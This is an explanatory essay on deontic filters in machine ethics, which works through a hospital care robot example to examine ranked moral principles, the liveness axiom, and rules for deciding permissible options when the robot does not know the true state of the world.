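# Deontic filters in machine ethics: which actions are permissible when the agent does not know the true state of the world

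## Background: moral constraints on machines and the hospital robot example

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave in morally acceptable ways. In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. One proposal of this kind is the deontic filter, a function that takes a state of the world and a set of options and returns the options that moral principles permit in that state. A system with such a filter first discards the options that the principles rule out, then pursues its goal with those that remain. However, the filter needs the state of the world as input, and a machine in a hospital or on a road rarely knows all of it.

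Three researchers at Saarland University in Germany, Baum, Hermanns and Speith, developed the idea over about five years. *From Machine Ethics to Machine Explainability and Back* (2018), presented at a symposium on artificial intelligence and mathematics (ISAIM) in Fort Lauderdale in January 2018, introduced a medical care robot as a toy example. Its main point was that even if engineers could verify that a robot behaves well, people would also need explanations of its decisions before they could justifiably trust it. The formal framework, including the deontic filter, followed in a workshop paper, *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019). The three wrote a longer journal version but withdrew it after the journal asked them to revise and resubmit. Speith then rewrote and simplified the formal part in a doctoral dissertation in philosophy, *Building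 Bridges for Better Machines* (2023). Speith concedes there that it "seems unclear how to compute" the filter outside the cases where the system's knowledge already settles which principles apply.

### Constraints instead of a moral agent

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four levels of machine ethics, which Tolmeijer and colleagues illustrate as follows. An assembly-line robot has an ethical impact merely because it replaces a worker. An autopilot is implicitly ethical because its designers built it to land passengers safely. An explicit ethical agent has moral premises in its program and uses them to decide. A full ethical agent can also justify its judgements. Moor's only examples of full ethical agents were human beings, partly because they have consciousness and free will.

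The deontic filter belongs with the explicit ethical agents and does not aim for the top level. Baum and colleagues describe their aim as "ethically constrained instrumental decision-making". Instrumental decision-making is the choice of good means to a given end, which engineers already know a fair amount about. The ethical constraint restricts which means the agent may use. For example, a care robot still aims to serve as many requests as it can, but the constraint rules out some ways of doing so.

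This differs from ordinary safety engineering mainly in how much the system has to adapt. A bank can build fixed safeguards into a cash machine to make it hard to exploit. According to Speith, such methods are no longer enough once a machine works in a changing environment, under high uncertainty, or with conflicting courses of action.

Speith gives several reasons not to install a complete moral theory in a machine, rather than only constraints. The plainest is that philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about which theory is correct. The theories were also written for humans, who have capacities that machines may lack. Finally, a theory can imply that it should not be installed. Speith cites a review by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who found that people wanted others to drive "utilitarian" cars, which would sacrifice their passengers if that produced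 the greatest total benefit, but would not drive one themselves. If nobody uses such cars, building them does not bring about the best consequences, so installing the theory is wrong by the theory's own standard.

Speith instead proposes a set of explicit principles that adherents of most plausible moral theories can accept, each for their own reasons. This reduces the disagreement but does not eliminate it, since somebody still has to choose the principles. People who hold quite different theories can agree that a robot should resuscitate a patient before it tidies a room, and the hospital example requires little agreement beyond that.

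### The hospital robot

The robot looks after up to three patients, each in a separate room. Corridors connect the rooms to one another and to a charging station, and the robot uses one unit of energy for every unit of distance it travels. Once it starts to charge, it cannot stop until the battery is full. Patients send requests, and each request corresponds to a task. Speith's version has five kinds of task: tidying up, fetching water, fetching a person, giving medicine and resuscitating. Tasks vary in priority (low, medium or high), energy use and duration, which makes 34 combinations. A resuscitation always has high priority, while fetching water may have any of the three.

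When a patient calls, the robot learns which room the call came from, but not the task or its priority. Baum and colleagues withhold the task and priority on purpose, because patients who could declare a priority would be tempted to declare the highest one every time to get preferential treatment. Instead, the robot has a probability distribution over the tasks that a request might involve.

A simplified version of the example is enough to compare ways of handling the uncertainty. One request is waiting, and the robot can either answer it or charge. It has enough battery to reach the patient and do the task, whatever it is, but not to return to the charger afterwards. (This ignores differences in how much energy the tasks use.) The request is an emergency, such as a resuscitation, with probability 0.1; a medium task, such as bringing medicine, with probability 0.3; and a trivial one, such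 as tidying up, with probability 0.6. These numbers are made up for illustration. Baum and colleagues assume that the robot has justified probabilities but do not give figures.

The robot lacks a fact about the patient, while the moral principles count as settled throughout. Uncertainty about which moral theory is right is a separate problem with its own literature, and it could arise even if the robot knew every fact about the ward.

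The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* begins by observing that important debates in ethics rest on thought experiments with perfect information. In the best known of these, a runaway trolley will certainly kill five people unless someone diverts it, in which case it will certainly kill one. The care robot, by contrast, has to choose before it knows whether anyone is dying.

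### World states, options and expected utility

In the framework of Baum and colleagues, a world state, written ω, assigns a value to every variable that describes the situation, such as the time of day, the robot's position, its energy level, the requests in the queue, and the task behind each request. It is a smaller, more practical counterpart to what philosophers call a possible world, a complete way things could be. Ω is the set of all world states. In the running example, "battery low, one request waiting, the request hides an emergency" is a world state if the other variables are taken as given.

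The robot knows only some of these values. Its knowledge state, θ, consists of the values of the known variables, here "battery low, one request waiting". If one lists the n variables so that the k known ones come first, the world states compatible with the robot's knowledge are

Ω_θ = {ω ∈ Ω : the first k values of ω are exactly θ}.

For the robot, this set has three members, one for each task the request might involve: ω_E for the emergency, ω_M for the medium task and ω_T for the trivial one. They are the same in everything the robot knows and differ only in the task.

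Each member of Ω_θ has a probability, P(ω | θ), which Baum and colleagues calculate by multiplying the probabilities of the unknown values, given what the robot knows. With one unknown variable, the probabilities are just 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With two waiting requests, the probability that both involve emergencies would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. This is correct only if the two are independent given the known facts, and they may well not be on a ward where patients might share an infection. A more serious restriction is that the framework requires known probabilities, for instance from past records. Baum and colleagues leave cases without them to future research.

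An option is an operation that the robot could perform now, and Φ is the set of options, here {Answer, Charge}. An action is an option that the robot has chosen and performed. Speith also requires that a system can perform only one option at a time. Φ therefore cannot contain both "drive from A to B" and "drive aggressively from A to B", because a system that does the second also does the first.

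To choose between options, an ordinary goal-directed system uses expected utility. A utility function U assigns a number to each resulting state of the world, high for good results and low for bad ones. The expected utility of an option is the average of these numbers, weighted by how likely each result is. Two things can be uncertain here: which world state is the actual one, and what the option will lead to in that state. The general formula therefore averages over both:

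EU(φ | θ) = Σ_{ω′ ∈ Ω} [ Σ_{ω ∈ Ω_θ} P(ω | θ) · Outcome(ω, φ, ω′) ] · U(ω′),

where Outcome(ω, φ, ω′) is the probability that option φ, performed in world state ω, leads to world state ω′. The system then picks an option with the highest expected utility.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that dealing with an emergency is worth 100, a medium task 10 and a trivial one 1, that ending up stranded with an empty battery costs 20, and that charging counts as 0. If each option has a certain result in each world state, then

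EU(Answer | θ) = 0.1 × (100 − 20) + 0.3 × (10 − 20) + 0.6 × (1 − 20) = −6.4.

Charging is better, so the robot charges, and in one case out of ten it leaves an emergency unanswered.

### Why the authors do not simply tune the utilities

One natural response is that a life should count for more than it does in this example. Baum and colleagues consider this, observing that if the reward for a rescue exceeds the penalty for an exhausted battery, human lives come out as more important than the operation of robots. This works when the robot knows that it faces an emergency. When the probability of an emergency is only 0.1, a reward five times the size of the penalty is still too small, as the calculation above shows. The reward would have to exceed 164 before answering became the better option. This is awkward, but a designer could still make the robot answer by setting the reward at 1,000.

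Their objection is that in some situations no such adjustment is enough. Suppose the robot is in a patient's room and must choose between resuscitating the patient and going back to charge. It has enough energy for the resuscitation but could not reach the charger afterwards. Other patients are likely to need resuscitation later, and only a charged robot could help them. If two later emergencies each have probability 0.8 and a rescue is worth v, staying yields v and leaving yields an expected 1.6v. The robot therefore leaves the dying patient, and raising v does not change this because it raises both values in the same proportion.

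Baum and colleagues think that at least some ethicists would call this wrong, and that the robot ought to save the life at stake now. For those who disagree, they have a second argument, which is about how to build robots and leaves open what an ideal agent would do. They argue that people who saw a robot abandon a dying patient for the sake of its battery would not come to trust it, and that people will not accept useful systems they do not trust. The car studies that Speith cites give this some indirect support, because they found that people reject a machine that trades off the lives in its care. But the argument rests on a plausible guess about how hospital patients would react, which is an empirical question.

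The claim that no assignment of utilities would suffice is also a little too strong. A designer could record in the world state whether the robot has abandoned someone and attach an enormous penalty to that. Speith discusses the general version of this approach, which philosophers call consequentialising. It recasts a rule-based theory as a theory about outcomes by counting adherence to a rule as a good consequence in itself. But the penalty would have to outweigh every possible sum of later benefits, and a penalty that large works as a prohibition. It seems better to state the prohibition explicitly, so that others can read and check it.

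Baum and colleagues want guarantees in advance that the system will not do certain things, which is probably the best reason for constraints. With a utility function, whether the robot stays with the patient depends on every other number in the calculation, including the probability of emergencies that have not happened yet. They grant that tuning the utility function might be enough for a full moral agent under a consequentialist morality, since such an agent would count the loss of trust among the effects of its actions, but the care robot is not such an agent.

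### Obligation, permission and prohibition

"Deontic" means concerning what ought to be, according to some moral, social or legal norm. In the traditional scheme described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, an act can be obligatory, permissible, impermissible (prohibited), omissible or optional. An omissible act is one the agent may leave undone, and an optional act is one the agent may either do or leave undone.

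Obligation and permission behave in many ways like necessity and possibility. What is necessary holds in every possible world, and what is obligatory happens in every world where agents do as they ought. What is permissible happens in at least one such world. The parallel fails in one respect, because whatever is necessary is also true, but people and machines often fail to do what is obligatory. The worlds where agents do as they ought are also easy to confuse with the set Ω_θ, which contains the states that the robot cannot rule out, whether or not agents behave well in them.

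When a robot has to do exactly one of two things, the set of permitted options determines all five deontic statuses. If that set is {Answer}, then answering is obligatory and charging is prohibited. If it is {Answer, Charge}, both are optional. A function that returns the permitted options therefore determines the deontic status of each option, but it needs a world state as input.

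## How the filter is defined when the world is known

Suppose for now that the robot knows which task lies behind the request, and so whether it is in ω_E, ω_M or ω_T. This never happens on the ward, but Speith thinks we should first define perfect behaviour under ideal circumstances and then look for approximations that a limited system can manage. The moral principles are therefore objective, meaning that what they permit depends on the facts and not on what the robot knows. (The framework also allows subjective principles, which apply once some fact is probable enough.) Speith adds the practical reason that laws and social norms describe the outward behaviour people expect of a machine, whatever sensors it has. This is less clear than it sounds, because many laws depend on what someone knew or should have known.

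### Principles as functions

A principle is a function ψ that takes a world state and returns a subset of the options:

ψ : Ω → 2^Φ,

where 2^Φ is the set of all subsets of Φ. The subset that ψ returns in ω is written Perm_ψ(ω) and contains the options that are permissible according to ψ alone. In many states a principle has nothing to restrict, and it then returns the whole of Φ. Speith says that ψ "applies" in ω if Perm_ψ(ω) ≠ Φ. In the 2019 paper, Baum and colleagues said that it "has grip". The condition of a principle is the set of world states in which it applies:

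c_ψ = {ω ∈ Ω : Perm_ψ(ω) ≠ Φ}.

Speith also allows each principle only two possible outputs, Φ and one restricted set. A principle is then a rule of the form "if the world state belongs to c_ψ, only options in the restricted set are permissible." A rule that left different options open by day and by night would count as two principles. This form makes the list of principles longer, but Speith prefers it because people ordinarily think of principles this way and because such principles are easier to rank and explain.

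The robot has two. Speith writes its filter as a list of cases, which one can split into a rescue principle and a battery principle:

- Rescue: if the task has high priority and the robot has enough energy to do it, only {Answer} is permissible.
- Battery: if the task has low priority and the robot does not have enough energy to do it and then return to the charger, only {Charge} is permissible.

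The 2019 version of the rescue principle had no clause about energy, so it obliged a robot with a flat battery to answer an emergency. The 2023 version removes this impossible demand, though perhaps not completely, because the condition as printed compares the battery only with the energy the task needs and appears to leave out the journey. A resuscitation uses five units, so a robot with five units left and a patient two units away would have to set off and would run out of energy before finishing. A designer would want to add the distance. In the running example, the omission makes no difference because the battery has enough energy for both the journey and the task.

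The other change from 2019 is to what a principle contains. Baum and colleagues had represented a principle as a condition and an ordering of all the options, and the options in the top class of the ordering were permissible. Speith's simpler functions keep only the top class. This doesn't change the filter's result, because the lower classes never affected it.

### Ranking the principles

Sometimes it is acceptable to break one principle to follow a more important one. In Speith's example, an agent can only lie or commit murder. Both principles apply, but the principle against murder permits only {Lie} and the principle against lying permits only {Murder}, so no option satisfies both. Yet it seems clear that, other things being equal, the agent may lie, and perhaps must.

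The framework sorts the set of principles, Ψ, into classes of equal importance and puts the classes in a strict order. The set and its ranking form the principle structure, P = ⟨Ψ, ⪰⟩. A designer who wants no hierarchy can put every principle into one class. However, the ranking must be complete, so for any two principles the designer must decide that one outranks the other or that they are equally important.

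Let Ψ^ω_max be the set of principles that apply in ω and belong to the highest class with any applicable member. The permissible set is the intersection of what these principles permit:

Perm_P(ω) = ⋂_{ψ ∈ Ψ^ω_max} Perm_ψ(ω).

The deontic filter is the function that returns the set of permissible options. If no principle applies, every option is permissible. Otherwise, the filter takes the intersection of the sets of options that satisfy each of the most important applicable principles, because an option should satisfy all of them. In Speith's example, the principle against murder is in a higher class than the principle against lying, so the filter returns {Lie}.

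For the hospital robot, where charging has utility 0, the results are as follows.

| World state | Principle that applies | Permissible set | Utility of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω_E (emergency) | Rescue | {Answer} | 80 |
| ω_M (medium task) | None | {Answer, Charge} | −10 |
| ω_T (trivial task) | Battery | {Charge} | −19 |

The rescue principle ranks above the battery principle, but this ranking does not affect the table. A request cannot have both high and low priority, so the two principles never apply in the same world state.

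Philosophers use an almost identical function for a different purpose, to represent the verdicts of a moral theory. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) defines a "rightness function", which assigns to each choice situation the set of permissible options. The paper also shows why a single ranking of options from best to worst cannot always replace this function. Suppose politeness forbids a guest to take the largest piece of cake on offer. The guest may take the medium piece when a large and a small one are also on offer, but not once the large one is gone. A fixed ranking would have to place the small piece above the medium one in the second case but not in the first. A function from world states to options can give both verdicts, because the world state can include which pieces are on offer.

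A rightness function records only the verdicts, and Dietrich and List stress that two theories can agree on every verdict for different reasons. The principle structure also records which principle ruled an option out.

### Dilemmas and liveness

Now suppose a designer had ranked the principles against lying and against murder equally. The intersection of {Lie} and {Murder} is empty, so the agent has no permissible option. Speith calls principles incompatible in a world state if the sets they permit there have no option in common. When principles in the highest applicable class are incompatible, philosophers call the result a genuine moral dilemma.

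Duties can conflict without creating a dilemma in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses a case from Plato in which someone has promised to return a borrowed weapon but could cause harm by doing so. Many do not consider this a genuine dilemma, because protecting people from harm is clearly more important than returning a borrowed item. The framework's ranking settles such cases, as it settles the choice between lying and murder.

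Philosophers disagree about whether there are genuine moral dilemmas. *Moral dilemmas* (Nair 2015) describes an argument against them from two principles of deontic logic. The first, agglomeration, holds that an agent who ought to do *a* and ought to do *b* ought to do both. The second holds that "ought" implies "can", so the agent must be able to do both. In a dilemma the agent cannot do both, so either one of the principles is false or there are no dilemmas. An argument for dilemmas starts from guilt, which is appropriate only for people who ought to have acted otherwise. After some hard choices, guilt seems appropriate whatever the person did. The filter assumes something like agglomeration because it intersects the demands of equally important principles, so it returns an empty set whenever those demands cannot be met together.

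Speith does not want to rule out dilemmas in theory, but sets them aside by adopting an axiom called liveness. For every world state ω and every class of principles Ψ_m,

⋂_{ψ ∈ Ψ_m} Perm_ψ(ω) ≠ ∅.

The filter therefore never returns the empty set, so the system always has at least one permissible action. The robot's two principles satisfy the axiom because they never apply together.

As printed, the axiom is stronger than necessary because it covers every class, while the filter uses only the highest class that applies. For example, two minor rules of equal rank, one about keeping the battery charged and one about greeting patients promptly, might conflict only during emergencies. The conflict is harmless because the filter uses the higher-ranked rescue principle in an emergency, but the axiom still forbids putting both rules in the same class. Requiring a non-empty intersection for Ψ^ω_max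 in each world state would be enough.

Checking the axiom is also laborious. A single world state is easy to check, by listing what each principle permits and seeing whether some option is on every list. But the number of world states doubles with every additional yes-or-no variable. Speith argues that the check is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. To show this, Speith translates the check into the satisfiability problem (SAT), which asks whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes a logical formula true.

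The translation does not quite work. It joins the descriptions of the permitted sets by "or", which makes the formula easy to satisfy because only one part has to be true. But another construction leads to a similar conclusion. For any logical formula, we can define two equally ranked principles that both apply exactly where the formula is true, one permitting only Answer and the other only Charge. Liveness then fails if and only if some world state makes the formula true, so a method that could find every violation of liveness could also solve SAT.

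This result concerns the worst case. Speith may be too pessimistic in concluding that guaranteeing liveness is practically infeasible for complex systems with thousands of principles. Existing SAT solvers handle many large formulas quickly, and designers can choose principles with simple conditions.

One way to avoid the empty set without the axiom, which Baum and colleagues mention in a footnote, is to take the union of the permitted sets in the highest applicable class instead of the intersection. The union is never empty as long as each principle permits something. However, if lying and murder rank equally, the union permits murder. It can also be too lax when there is no dilemma. If one principle permits {a, b} and another permits {b, c}, then b satisfies both, but the union also permits a and c. A designer could avoid this second problem, though not the first, by using the union only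 when the intersection is empty.

Speith considers another method, which brings back the orderings of 2019. One option ranks at least as high as another overall only if every principle in the relevant class agrees, and an option is permissible if no other option beats it. Some option is always unbeaten, so the method guarantees liveness. Speith worries about a case in which one principle ranks resuscitating a patient first and comforting the relatives second, while another ranks helping the doctors first and comforting the relatives second. The rule as stated permits all three options, because the two orderings disagree about every pair and so no option beats another. Speith instead says that the robot would be permitted only to comfort the relatives, which seems wrong to him. In this case the rule is even more permissive than the union. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic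 Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, instead choose the decision with the smallest weighted total of violations.

One can also give up liveness. Baum and colleagues think that in very dangerous settings, such as autonomous weapons, people will demand hard guarantees even if the system sometimes has no permissible option and stops. This seems reasonable for a weapon, where stopping is usually the safer failure. It is much less attractive for a care robot, since stopping during an emergency in effect leaves the patient alone.

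Even where the axiom holds, it covers only one decision at a time. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) models rule-based ethics over whole sequences of actions. A sequence is admissible only if it satisfies the constraints at every step, so the admissible set tends to shrink as the agent plans further ahead. In extreme cases the set is empty, which the paper calls "moral infeasibility". The hospital robot shows why later steps matter. In ω_M it is permitted to bring a patient medicine and strand itself. If another patient then needs resuscitation, the robot lacks the energy to save them, so the rescue principle does not apply and the robot has still followed its principles at every step.

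### The hard filter

The ordinary filter ignores principles below the highest applicable class, even when the agent could easily respect them too. Suppose the agent in Speith's example has a third option, silence. The principle against murder now permits {Lie, Silence}, and the principle against lying permits {Murder, Silence}. The filter applies only the principle against murder and returns {Lie, Silence}, so it permits the lie even though silence would satisfy both principles.

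This could happen often, because a principle applies whenever it excludes at least one option. A prohibition at the top of the ranking therefore applies whenever the agent can break it. Speith offers Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a model for ranked principles. The First Law forbids a robot to injure people, and the Second requires it to obey orders that do not conflict with the First. If a robot told to fetch water could also push a patient over, the First Law applies. The ordinary filter would then disregard the Second Law, and the robot would be free to ignore the order.

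Speith's "hard" deontic filter avoids this. It begins with the options that the highest applicable class permits and goes down the ranking, keeping only those that each lower class also permits. It stops when another step would leave no options. For the agent who can stay silent, it returns {Silence}. If the agent has only the two original options, applying the principle against lying would leave none, so the filter stops before that step and returns {Lie}.

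The dissertation's pseudocode for this procedure contains an error. At each step, it replaces the current set with the union, rather than the intersection, of that set and the actions the remaining principles permit. In the original example, the pseudocode starts with {Lie}, removes the principle against murder, and adds what the principle against lying permits. The result is {Lie, Murder}, so the printed algorithm permits murder. Replacing the union with an intersection gives the procedure that Speith describes.

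Speith presents the hard filter as a variation that is sometimes useful when the agent has full knowledge. It seems closer than the ordinary filter to what people mean by a ranking of principles, and a designer with more than two options would probably want it. Oddly, though, the search ends at the first conflict. If the third class is incompatible with what the first two leave, the filter never applies the fourth, even if the agent could have respected it.

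The two filters always agree for the hospital robot because it has only two options. Any principle that applies leaves just one, so the lower classes cannot change the result.

### Filtering, choosing and picking

The filter says which options are permissible but not which of them to perform. With full knowledge, the complete procedure has three steps. The system filters the options, chooses those with the highest utility among the ones that remain, and picks one at random if several are equally good:

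dec(Φ, ω) = pick(dec_inst(dec_filter(Φ, ω), ω)).

Here dec_filter is the deontic filter, and dec_inst returns the options with the best outcome for the system's goal. In ω_E only answering passes the filter, so the robot answers. In ω_M both options pass, and the robot charges because charging has a value of 0 and answering has a value of −10. In ω_T the robot charges because only charging is permissible.

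A robot with no filter would do the same in all three states. With these numbers, the utilities and the principles happen to agree whenever the robot knows the task. They conflict in the case of the dying patient, where the instrumentally best option is Charge but the permissible set is {Answer}. The robot stays because it filters first.

The order of the steps matters because the two sets can be disjoint. If the robot chose first, it would keep only Charge, which the filter would then remove, leaving no options. If liveness holds, filtering first always leaves at least one option. Speith's own reason for filtering first is that moral permissibility should take precedence over the system's goal. This precedence is absolute, so no gain in utility can make an impermissible option available.

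### The acceptable region

The same structure appears in work with a different starting point. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat norms as constraints to satisfy and values as quantities to maximise. The norms mark out an "acceptable region" of pairs of states and actions. If AR(s) is the set of acceptable actions in state s, and v(s, a) measures how well action a promotes some value there, the agent should choose

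a*(s) = argmax v(s, a), subject to a ∈ AR(s).

This expresses filtering and then choosing in a single line. An empty AR(s) means that a conflict of norms is unresolved, as an empty permissible set does in Speith's framework.

The comparison brings out two choices in the deontic filter that are easy to miss. One is how to treat actions that no norm covers. Sileno and Zurek distinguish a permissive default, under which everything not forbidden is acceptable, from a restrictive one, under which only explicitly permitted or obligatory actions are. The deontic filter is permissive, so both options are acceptable in ω_M, where no principle applies. Under a restrictive default, the robot would have no acceptable action in ω_M until someone wrote a norm for medium tasks.

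The other choice is how to resolve conflicts between norms. Speith's ranking is fixed in advance and holds in every world state. Sileno and Zurek argue that conflicts arise in particular situations and need to be resolved there, partly by considering the values at stake. For instance, a system might override a norm only when doing so prevents more than a certain amount of harm. This could help answer a familiar objection, which Speith also discusses, that following strict rules can sometimes lead to disaster. But if a large enough estimate of harm can suspend a norm, whether the robot stays with a dying patient may again depend on how likely the later emergencies are.

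## When partial knowledge is enough, and where the definition gives out

The framework defines the deontic filter, dec_filter(Φ, ω), for a world state ω. The hospital robot cannot tell whether the actual world state is ω_E, ω_M or ω_T, so it needs a version defined for its knowledge state θ, dec_filter(Φ, θ).

With expected utility, the robot can easily handle uncertainty about the world by averaging numbers over the possible world states. The filter returns sets of options, and there is no obvious way to average {Answer} and {Charge}. Sometimes, however, the robot doesn't need an average, because what it knows already determines which options are permissible.

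### The limiting case

Speith describes one situation of this kind. Call a principle a candidate if, in at least one possible world state, it applies and no higher-ranked principle does. The set of candidates is

Ψ^θ_max = {ψ ∈ Ψ : ψ ∈ Ψ^ω_max for some ω ∈ Ω_θ}.

Speith states that if every candidate applies in every possible world state, the filter gives the same result for θ as for the actual world state. He gives no detailed proof, but one takes only four steps.

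1. Take any two possible world states, ω₁ and ω₂, and let ψ be a top-ranked applicable principle in ω₁. Then ψ is a candidate, so it also applies in ω₂.
2. Suppose that some higher-ranked principle applied in ω₂, and let χ be a top-ranked one there. Then χ is a candidate too, so it applies in ω₁, where it outranks ψ. This contradicts the choice of ψ, so ψ must be top-ranked in ω₂ as well.
3. The same argument works with ω₁ and ω₂ exchanged. The two world states therefore have the same top-ranked principles.
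4. Each principle has a single restricted set, so it permits the same options wherever it applies. The filter intersects the same sets in ω₁ and ω₂ and returns the same result.

If there are no candidates, no principle applies in any possible world state, and the filter returns Φ in all of them. Either way, the robot can run the filter on any member of Ω_θ. As long as its knowledge is correct, Ω_θ contains the actual world state, so the result is right.

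The fourth step fails if a principle can have several restricted sets. Speith suggests in a footnote that designers might eventually merge all the principles into one function with the ranking built in. For the robot, this merged principle would return {Answer} in ω_E and {Charge} in ω_T. If those were the only two possibilities, it would be the only candidate and would apply in both, but it would give opposite verdicts. The framework would therefore lose its limiting case if the principles were merged.

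The proof also assumes that the robot has the same options in every possible world state. Speith makes this assumption for simplicity and gives an example where it is doubtful. A robot stands at the door of one of three rooms, does not know which, and has a different access code for each. If all three codes count as options, it has a two-thirds chance of trying a wrong one. If none does, it may be unable to enter. Speith also mentions liveness at this point, but the proof does not use it. Liveness only guarantees that the common result is not empty.

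The running example is not a limiting case, since the rescue principle is a candidate because of ω_E but does not apply in ω_M or ω_T. The example would be a limiting case if the robot knew that the task had high priority. Three of Speith's 34 combinations have high priority: fetching water, fetching a person and resuscitating. A robot with enough energy for any of these would not need to know which one it faced.

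### A wider condition

Speith finds it unclear how to compute the filter in all other cases, which concedes too much. The robot's knowledge fixes the permissible set exactly when

Perm_P(ω) = Perm_P(ω′) for all ω, ω′ ∈ Ω_θ.

If all the world states that the robot cannot tell apart have the same permissible set, that set is also correct for the actual state. Otherwise, at least two of these states have different permissible sets, and no function of θ alone can give the correct set for both. The argument does not depend on the form of the principles, so it also applies to principles with several restricted sets.

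Every limiting case meets this condition, but some cases that meet it are not limiting cases. Suppose the hospital adds a principle that permits only {Answer} when a patient has fallen out of bed. The robot knows that a call is either an emergency or a fall, but not which. Both principles are candidates and neither applies in both world states, so this is not a limiting case, but the permissible set is {Answer} in both states. The robot therefore knows what it must do without knowing which principle requires it. That is enough for it to act well, but less useful for explaining the decision afterwards, which matters to Speith.

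Full knowledge is therefore sufficient for deontic filtering but not necessary. Database researchers have a similar result about tables with missing entries. The doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) distinguishes a query's certain answers, which are correct however one fills the gaps, from its possible answers, which are correct for at least one way of filling them. A query counts as complete if the two sets of answers are the same. Options permissible in every possible world state correspond to certain answers, and options permissible in at least one correspond to possible answers. These two sets of options coincide exactly when the permissible set is the same everywhere in Ω_θ.

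The robot needs even less knowledge to act permissibly. If the permissible actions are {a, b} in one possible world state and {b, c} in another, the robot cannot work out which set applies, but it can safely do b.

### Three simple lifting rules

A lifting rule turns verdicts about single world states into one verdict for a knowledge state. Three rules need nothing beyond the ordinary filter and, in one case, the probabilities:

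- Intersection: an option is permissible if it is permissible in every possible world state, ⋂_{ω ∈ Ω_θ} Perm_P(ω).
- Union: an option is permissible if it is permissible in at least one possible world state, ⋃_{ω ∈ Ω_θ} Perm_P(ω).
- Most probable world: an option is permissible if it is permissible in the world state with the highest P(ω | θ).

The table gives their results for the robot, first in the running example and then in variations where the robot can rule out one of the tasks.

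| Tasks still possible | Intersection | Union | Most probable world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, medium, trivial | ∅ | {Answer, Charge} | {Charge} |
| Emergency, medium | {Answer} | {Answer, Charge} | {Answer, Charge} |
| Medium, trivial | {Charge} | {Answer, Charge} | {Charge} |
| Emergency, trivial | ∅ | {Answer, Charge} | {Charge} |

In the running example, the intersection is empty even though the principles satisfy the liveness axiom. That axiom covers only conflicts within one world state, but this conflict is between two states, since the robot must answer in ω_E and charge in ω_T. If the robot stopped at this point, it would not gain a full battery either.

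The union rule removes an option only if it is impermissible in every possible world state, so it never excludes an option that is in fact permissible. (In a footnote, Baum and colleagues mention a different union, which combines principles within a single world state.) Even this rule may be too strict, since an option that is permissible in no possible world state can sometimes seem the right one. In the robot's case, the rule removes nothing, so the choice depends on expected utility and the robot charges, as it would without a filter.

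The most-probable-world rule has a counterpart in research on searching and planning. The review *Olfactory Search* (2024), on finding the source of a smell, describes the Most Likely State method, in which the searcher moves towards the most likely position of the source. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (2024) tests the same idea in planning problems, some of which require the agent to gather information first. Acting on the most likely state is a reasonable shortcut when a wrong guess does little harm and the searcher can correct it. In the hospital, the most likely task is trivial, so the rule permits only charging, despite a one-in-ten chance that someone is dying. It would still permit only charging if the chance of an emergency were 0.49 and the chance of a trivial task 0.51.

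The rule's result can also change when the designer describes the same situation in more detail. Suppose the emergency is a resuscitation, the medium task is bringing medicine and the trivial one is tidying up. In Speith's full version, tidying up covers 25 world states, one for each combination of energy use and duration. If these are equally likely, each has probability 0.6 / 25 = 0.024. Bringing medicine at medium priority is a single state with probability 0.3, so it is now the most probable, and the rule permits both options instead of only charging.

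Adding up the probabilities of all the world states in which an option is permissible fixes this. *Olfactory Search* describes a similar method, action voting, which picks the action most likely to be the best one. Charging is permissible with probability 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 and answering with probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, however finely one divides the tasks. But charging still has the higher total, because the totals don't reflect how bad it would be to charge in ω_E.

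None of these rules makes the robot answer.

### Objections to the intersection rule

Speith rejects the intersection rule because it is ad hoc, often leaves no options, and does not account for the probabilities of the world states or the ranking of the principles.

The charge that the rule is ad hoc is weak, because the rule follows from a simple idea, that one should do only what is certain to be permissible, and other fields reached it independently. Gheerbrant, Libkin and colleagues (2023) call certain answers the "gold standard" for databases with missing values in *Querying Incomplete Data*. If a record places a patient in ward 3 but omits their allergies, the patient is a certain answer to "who is in ward 3?" but not to "who can safely take penicillin?" Few people would want a hospital database to include that patient in its answer to the second question.

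Designers of learning agents use a similar but somewhat stricter rule than the intersection rule. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied agents that learn by trial and error and cannot observe the whole state. Their shield, a component that removes unsafe actions, tracks all the states the agent might be in and allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whichever of those states is the real one. This is stricter because an action might be safe in each state taken separately, when the agent knows the state and so knows what to do next, but unsafe for an agent that will still be uncertain at the next step.

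The objection about emptiness is more serious, and the running example supports it. Carr and colleagues face the same problem, since a shield that only avoids bad states may block every action, so they use shields that also keep the agent out of dead ends, from which it could no longer reach its goal. Something similar might work in the hospital. If the robot has enough battery for the return journey, the battery principle does not apply in any of the three world states, and the intersection is {Answer}. A robot that recharged early enough would rarely face an empty set, though it would spend more time at the charger, where it cannot respond to calls.

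Another remedy is to give the robot more options. If the principles also allowed it to call a nurse in every world state, the intersection would contain that option. But Speith points out that a fallback option that is always permissible will not remain a last resort. The robot would be allowed to call a nurse even when it could resuscitate a patient itself and knew that the patient needed it.

Database theory has a fallback that needs no new options. When no answer is certain, Gheerbrant and colleagues consider "best answers". One answer is better than another if it is correct in every possible world where the other is correct, and in at least one more. An answer is best if no other is better. Applied to options, this rule gives the ordinary intersection when that is not empty, and it always leaves at least one option. But it does not help the robot choose between answering, which is permissible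 in {ω_E, ω_M}, and charging, which is permissible in {ω_M, ω_T}. Both options are best because neither set contains the other.

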